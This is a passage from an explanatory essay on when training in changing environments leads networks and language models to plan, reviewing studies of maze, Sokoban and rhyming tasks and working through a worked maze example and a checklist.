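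Ritter and colleagues also looked at how the successful network worked and found that its internal process resembled value iteration, a standard planning method that spreads value outward from the goal. Places one step from the goal get a high value, places two steps away a slightly lower one, and so on. An agent can then reach the goal by always moving to the neighboring place with the highest value.

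This is much stronger evidence of planning than the two-step task because a fixed set of responses could not have solved the problem. However, varied conditions were not enough to produce planning. The unsuccessful agents faced the same new places and changing goals, but their networks were not suited to planning over what they remembered. Predicting whether changing conditions will produce a planner therefore requires considering the network as well as the environment.

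In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024), the agent was a network that could choose when to plan. It moved through mazes of 4 × 4 locations, where the walls and the goal changed only between episodes. Each time the agent reached the goal, it was moved to a random location and had to find its way back.

At each step, the agent could either move or imagine a sequence of moves, which Jensen and colleagues call a rollout. Each episode lasted 20 seconds, enough for 50 moves of 400 milliseconds each. A rollout took 120 milliseconds, so it was worthwhile only if it saved more than 0.3 of a move on average. The network learned to use rollouts when they helped, and its pattern of rollouts resembled the pattern of times people spent thinking in the same mazes.

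*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* explains that this type of network uses a learned model of its environment to generate imagined experience, which changes the network's choices through its activations. The slow process trains a network that can plan within an episode, which is roughly what we would expect from the argument from changing environments.

Jensen and colleagues built the ability to perform rollouts into the agent, so it only had to learn what to imagine, when to do so and how to use the result. Their experiment shows that a network with this ability can learn to plan when planning is worth the time, but not how often training would produce a planner in a network without it.

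### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for planning in an agent whose network had no built-in planning procedure. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. A good player therefore has to consider the effects of a push before making it.

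The agent was a three-layer recurrent network that processed the board three times before every move. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained it, without a model of the game or a built-in search procedure. Each episode had a new board but the same rules.

Bush and colleagues tested for planning in three stages:

1. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's intentions from its activations. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which side, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction.
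2. They used the probes to follow the agent's plans as they developed. The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent revised parts that would not work. The process resembled a search from both ends at once.
3. They changed the activations to insert a different plan. The agent then tended to follow it, so the plans influenced its moves and were not just a by-product.

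The plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when given extra processing time before its first move. This improvement is another sign of planning, because a network that only looked up stored responses would gain little from the extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*. Their agent sometimes paced in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more time to process the board. Someone watching only its behavior might have taken the pacing for a mistake. They could also control the agent's later moves by changing its activations.

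The Sokoban agent planned, but it could see the whole board and so had no hidden conditions to discover. The two-step network adapted to hidden changes without needing to plan. Planning and learning within an episode are therefore separate abilities, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

If an episode is a lifetime, this result fits the second form of the argument from changing environments, in which conditions stay the same within a life but differ between lives. Every board is new and one bad push can make it unsolvable, so an agent cannot learn a board by trial and error while playing it. But the rules are the same on every board, so the weights can store a model of how pushing works. Short lives should favor planning over habit under these conditions.

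The fit does not prove that variety caused the planning. Sokoban also rewards looking ahead because early pushes have consequences many moves later, and a network that processes the board several times per move has the computation to do so. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers could train one copy of the network on a few boards repeated many times and another on new boards throughout, with the same number of updates. If variety is responsible, the probes should find plans that influence moves mainly in the network trained on new boards.

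### Looking ahead in language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, also reports signs of planning in a language model. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented words that could end it, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word instead.

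The interventions in this internal test show that the intended ending shaped the words before it. This meets one requirement of planning, because the model chose words in view of what would come later. It is less clear that the model compared several complete lines and evaluated each one, as a search through routes would.

The same task can also produce a different result in another model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and counted it as planning only if it represented a later word in advance and that representation influenced the words leading up to it. Gemma wrote its rhymes without such a plan, selecting each rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. On short programming problems, it planned in some places and improvised in others, even within one answer.

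Training the model to follow instructions refined planning it could already do, so some of the ability came from pretraining. Rhymes and programs contain early words that make sense only because of later ones, so a model that anticipates the later words can predict the early ones better. This is a more obvious explanation for the planning than changing conditions.

Neither study compared models trained in stable conditions with models trained in changing ones. In both, researchers examined a trained model with fixed weights as it processed one context, and conditions didn't change within that context. The results bear on whether language models can plan, but not on whether a context window is the right counterpart of an animal's lifetime.

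Language models can also write out their reasoning before they act. A model might list three ways to fix a program, predict what each would break and then choose one. If the text guides the choice, this is planning in the ordinary sense, with part of the work done in the text instead of in the activations. But a model can also settle on an action first and write a justification for it afterward. Researchers can check by changing a prediction in the written plan, for example so that the chosen fix appears to break something important. If the model still chooses the same fix every time, the written plan probably did not determine its choice.

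## Working out the prediction for one maze task under each choice

The three readings are easiest to compare on a single task. The task below is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

A simulated mouse stands at the center of a maze with four arms, one of which holds food. An episode consists of 20 visits to arms. Each visit to the arm with food earns 1 point, and the program then refills that arm. The program redraws the food's location every *K* episodes, with each arm equally likely, so on average one redraw in four leaves the food where it was. The mouse gets no signal that a redraw has happened. As in the earlier maze example, the training run lasts a million episodes, with one update every 50 episodes.

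### Searching, storing a choice, and doing both

A network can earn points here by starting a new search in every episode. It tries the arms in turn until it finds the food, stores that arm's location in its activations and stays there. It is equally likely to visit 0, 1, 2 or 3 empty arms before finding the food, which is 1.5 on average, so it earns 20 − 1.5 = 18.5 points per episode, whatever the value of *K*.

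Another network stores one arm in its weights and goes there on all 20 visits. Once it has learned the right arm, it earns 20. After a redraw, it keeps going to the old arm for *L* episodes, until the updates have changed its preference. The old arm is still right a quarter of the time, so the network averages 5 points in these episodes. Over the *K* episodes between redraws, it averages

(5*L* + 20(*K* − *L*)) / *K* = 20 − 15*L*/*K*

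as long as *K* is at least *L*. This is more than 18.5 only if 15*L*/*K* is less than 1.5, so a stored choice beats searching only if *K* is greater than 10*L*.

A third network tries its stored arm first and searches the others if that arm is empty. In the *L* episodes after a redraw, the stored arm is wrong three times out of four. A wrong first visit is followed by 0, 1 or 2 more, for an average of 2 fruitless visits in all. Three-quarters of 2 is 1.5, so the network earns 18.5 in these episodes and 20 in the rest:

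(18.5*L* + 20(*K* − *L*)) / *K* = 20 − 1.5*L*/*K*

That is at least as good as either of the other strategies. The table assumes that relearning takes 1,000 episodes, or 20 updates.

| Episodes between redraws (*K*) | Search afresh | Stored arm only | Stored arm, then search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 | 5 | 18.5 |
| 1,000 | 18.5 | 5 | 18.5 |
| 5,000 | 18.5 | 17 | 19.7 |
| 10,000 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 19.85 |
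| 100,000 | 18.5 | 19.85 | 19.985 |
| No redraws, once learned | 18.5 | 20 | 20 |

The table slightly overstates the combined strategy's advantage because it uses the same *L* for both networks, and *L* may differ. With an outdated arm, the second network loses 15 points per episode but the third loses only 1.5, so the updates correct the third network's arm less strongly. Even so, the combined strategy stays ahead of the stored arm unless its relearning takes more than ten times as long.

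The length of the episode matters too. With *V* visits (at least three), a search still loses 1.5 points, but a wrong stored arm loses three-quarters of *V* points. The stored arm then beats searching only if *K* exceeds *VL*/2, which is 2*L* for an episode of 4 visits and 100*L* for one of 200. The threshold changes with the length of a life, as it does for the slot machines of Lange and Sprekeler.

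### One schedule, three kinds of life

Now suppose *K* is 5,000. The program draws 200 locations in the course of the run, and each one lasts for 100 updates.

If an episode is a lifetime, the food never moves during a life, so the version of the argument that depends on change within a life makes no prediction here. The location does change between lives, but it stays the same for 5,000 lives in a row, so the weights have time to adapt. With *L* at 1,000, the best network stores the current arm in its weights and searches when that arm is empty. If relearning took only 200 episodes, a network that always went to the stored arm would earn 19.4, and the ability to search would add just 0.54, so training might well produce a network that never searches. In either case, the prediction is about the network and how it uses its activations over 20 visits.

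If the whole run is a lifetime, the food's location is redrawn about 200 times within it, and the learner is the program that updates the weights. Suppose this program trains a network without memory, which can only store which arm to enter. The network spends a fifth of its life relearning and loses 15 percent of the possible reward. A program that halved the relearning time would raise the average reward from 17 to 18.5, so developers who compared programs by their reward over whole runs should come to prefer it. They would have little reason to prefer a program that plans, because the network has only one habit to replace and does so well before the next redraw.

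If a context window is a lifetime, the prediction depends on whether the window spans a redraw. Suppose a language model reads a transcript of successive episodes, again at 1,000 tokens per episode. If each window holds 100 episodes, about one window in 50 includes a redraw. If each holds 1,000, about one in five does. If the developer starts a new window at every redraw, no window includes one.

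In a window of 1,000 episodes without a redraw, a model needs to search only once, which loses it 1.5 points out of 20,000. If a redraw comes halfway through the window, a model that never revises its first discovery loses on average three-quarters of the remaining 10,000 points, or 7,500. Even if only one window in five includes such a redraw, the average loss is about 1,500 points per window, so training should strongly favor a model that searches again when an arm turns out to be empty.

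Longer windows also change the outer loop. If each update covered 50 windows of 1,000 episodes, it would average over ten locations, so the weights could no longer track the current arm. A million episodes would provide only 20 updates, so the model would need to have learned to search in earlier training.

| If a lifetime is | Within one lifetime, the food | The argument predicts | The learner concerned |
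|---|---|---|---|
| An episode | Stays in one arm | Nothing from change within a life; from change between lives, a stored arm with a search as backup | The network, using its activations |
| A context window | Stays in one arm, unless the window spans a redraw | One search per window, plus a new search after a redraw if training windows include them | The language model, using its context |
| The training run | Is redrawn about 200 times | Faster relearning, if developers select among programs | The program that updates the weights |

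These predictions can all be true at once because they concern different learners. The food's location was redrawn 200 times in the run but never within an episode, so training never tested whether the network could cope with food that moves during an episode. Concluding from the 200 redraws that the network must have learned to do this would combine the change from one row with the learner from another.

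A mouse doesn't need to work out consequences to stay where it finds food and otherwise try another arm, so none of the three predictions is about planning.

### Adding a reason to plan

Planning can be useful in a maze of 5 × 5 cells. The mouse starts in one cell and has to reach a goal in another, and walls block some of the links between neighboring cells. If the layout never changes, a network can instead store, for each of the 25 possible goals, the best move from each of the other 24 cells. These 600 moves are enough even if the goal changes in every episode, provided the network knows where the goal is.

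A table of this kind can produce behavior that looks like planning. In Lange and Sprekeler's maze, agents that had found the large reward returned to it by a shorter route than the one they had explored. When too little time was left to reach it, they headed for the nearer reward. Lange and Sprekeler describe this as a hallmark of model-based behavior. However, only the rewards moved in their 6 × 6 grid, so the shorter routes could have come from a table of 36 × 35 = 1,260 stored moves, one for each pair of current square and target square.

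The layout can also vary. A 5 × 5 grid has 40 links between neighboring cells, and if each can be open or closed, there are 2⁴⁰ layouts, or about 10¹². *Number of connected spanning subgraphs in the n X n grid graph* (Howroyd, 2023) lists 10,286,937,043 that connect every cell, about 1 percent of the total. Of these, 557,568,000 are "perfect" mazes, which have exactly one route between any two cells, according to *Number of spanning trees in n X n grid*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

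If the program redraws the layout every episode, the network cannot solve the task by storing a full table of moves. A run of a million episodes includes less than 0.2 percent of even the perfect mazes, and a full table for those mazes would need over 300 billion moves, while the network has 10,000 weights.

The size of the grid matters because a large enough network could begin to memorize the mazes on a small one. According to OEIS, a 4 × 4 grid has only 100,352 perfect mazes, so a million episodes would show each of them about ten times.

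The schedule that was slow for four arms is also fast for a grid. Suppose a layout lasts for 5,000 episodes and each episode teaches the network one randomly chosen move out of the 600. The average number of episodes before every move has come up at least once is

600 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/600) ≈ 4,200

By then, the layout is about to change. Ku and colleagues point to the same calculation for their character labels. In a real episode, the network would learn several moves along one route, but it would also need to encounter most moves more than once. A planner only has to find out which of the 40 links are open.

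A mouse that isn't using a table could be following a simple rule instead of planning. In a perfect maze, it can reach any goal by keeping to the left-hand wall. It crosses each of the 24 open links at most twice, so it arrives in fewer than 48 moves, well within the limit of 100. If training rewards only arrival, this rule earns as much reward as planning. Planning earns more if training also penalizes each move, because the rule often leads the mouse into dead ends that a planner would avoid.

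A long training run can also reduce how much a network visibly plans, even when nearly every maze is new. Jensen and colleagues trained their maze agent, which could pause to imagine moves, on 8 million episodes drawn from about 273 million combinations of walls and goals, so it met at most about 3 percent of them. Networks of every size imagined moves less often and reacted more directly as they gained experience, though smaller networks tended to rely on imagined moves more. After training, the agent still imagined moves on about 30 percent of its steps, and it collected less reward when the researchers prevented this.

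All of this assumes that the program draws a new layout each time. Developers may instead reuse a fixed set of layouts, and then what the network can memorize depends little on how many layouts are possible. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that agents trained on 20,000 random mazes still did much worse on new ones. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels. The number needed depends on the task. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) found that, in a simple mathematical model, performance on new tasks got worse during training with 10 training tasks but improved steadily with 100.

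If every episode has a truly new layout, two of the three readings lead to similar predictions. If an episode is a lifetime, each life has its own layout, so training should favor a network that plans within the episode. If a context window of 100 episodes is a lifetime, the layout changes 99 times within a life, which also favors planning because a route from one episode is useless in the next. Both predictions require that the network can see or discover the walls, that short routes earn more reward, and that the network has enough computation to compare routes. If the training run is a lifetime, the argument again concerns the program, so any planner it predicts would be in the code.

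### A checklist for a real training setup

The same steps work for published experiments that give enough detail. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, for example, trained language models on five games, including Minesweeper and a word-guessing game, and tested them on mazes and a code-breaking game that they had not trained on. The checklist gives the four tests for a lifetime in the order to apply them, with the answers for this experiment.

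1. Find out when the network loses its memory, and check that rewards reach across the whole span. Here the model made three attempts at the same puzzle in one context, and its reward was the number of successful attempts. A lifetime is therefore three attempts.

2. List what changes and how long each thing stays the same. The hidden word or board stayed the same for all three attempts, and the rules of each game never changed. Conditions differed only between lifetimes.

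3. Count the different conditions and how often each one returns. The five games had 512 puzzles each, or 2,560 in total. Training used 100 updates of 64 contexts, with four contexts per puzzle, so it drew a puzzle 1,600 times and the average puzzle came up less than once. Some setups bring old conditions back on purpose. In *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* (2025), an episode uses either a new maze or mazes from the last five, which rewards recognition as well as exploration. Recognition can be much quicker than learning afresh. In calculations by Gibson and colleagues, an ideal predictor needed about 100 symbols to recognize a familiar process and use it well, while one that worked out the process from scratch needed about 10,000 to do comparably well.

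4. Estimate how long the weights need to relearn after a change, and compare this with how long conditions last. In this experiment, all the contexts for a puzzle could fall within a single update, after which the puzzle might never return. The weights had little chance to store its answer.

5. Work out what learning costs and earns within one lifetime. A first attempt spent gathering information could lose one success and make two others possible. On unfamiliar mazes, the trained model succeeded in 55 percent of third attempts, compared with 45 percent for a model trained on single attempts.

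6. Look for a simpler rule that would earn as much as planning. A model could improve on its third attempt just by avoiding routes that had failed. Shorter routes are not proof of planning either. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes agents whose routes through 10 × 10 mazes got shorter from one attempt to the next, and warns that short routes alone do not show a deep understanding of the maze.

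7. Write down the prediction, naming the lifetime and the learner together. For this experiment, it would be that the language model, with its weights fixed, gets better over three attempts at an unfamiliar puzzle by using what is in its context. To predict planning as well, one would need puzzles in which avoiding past mistakes is not enough.
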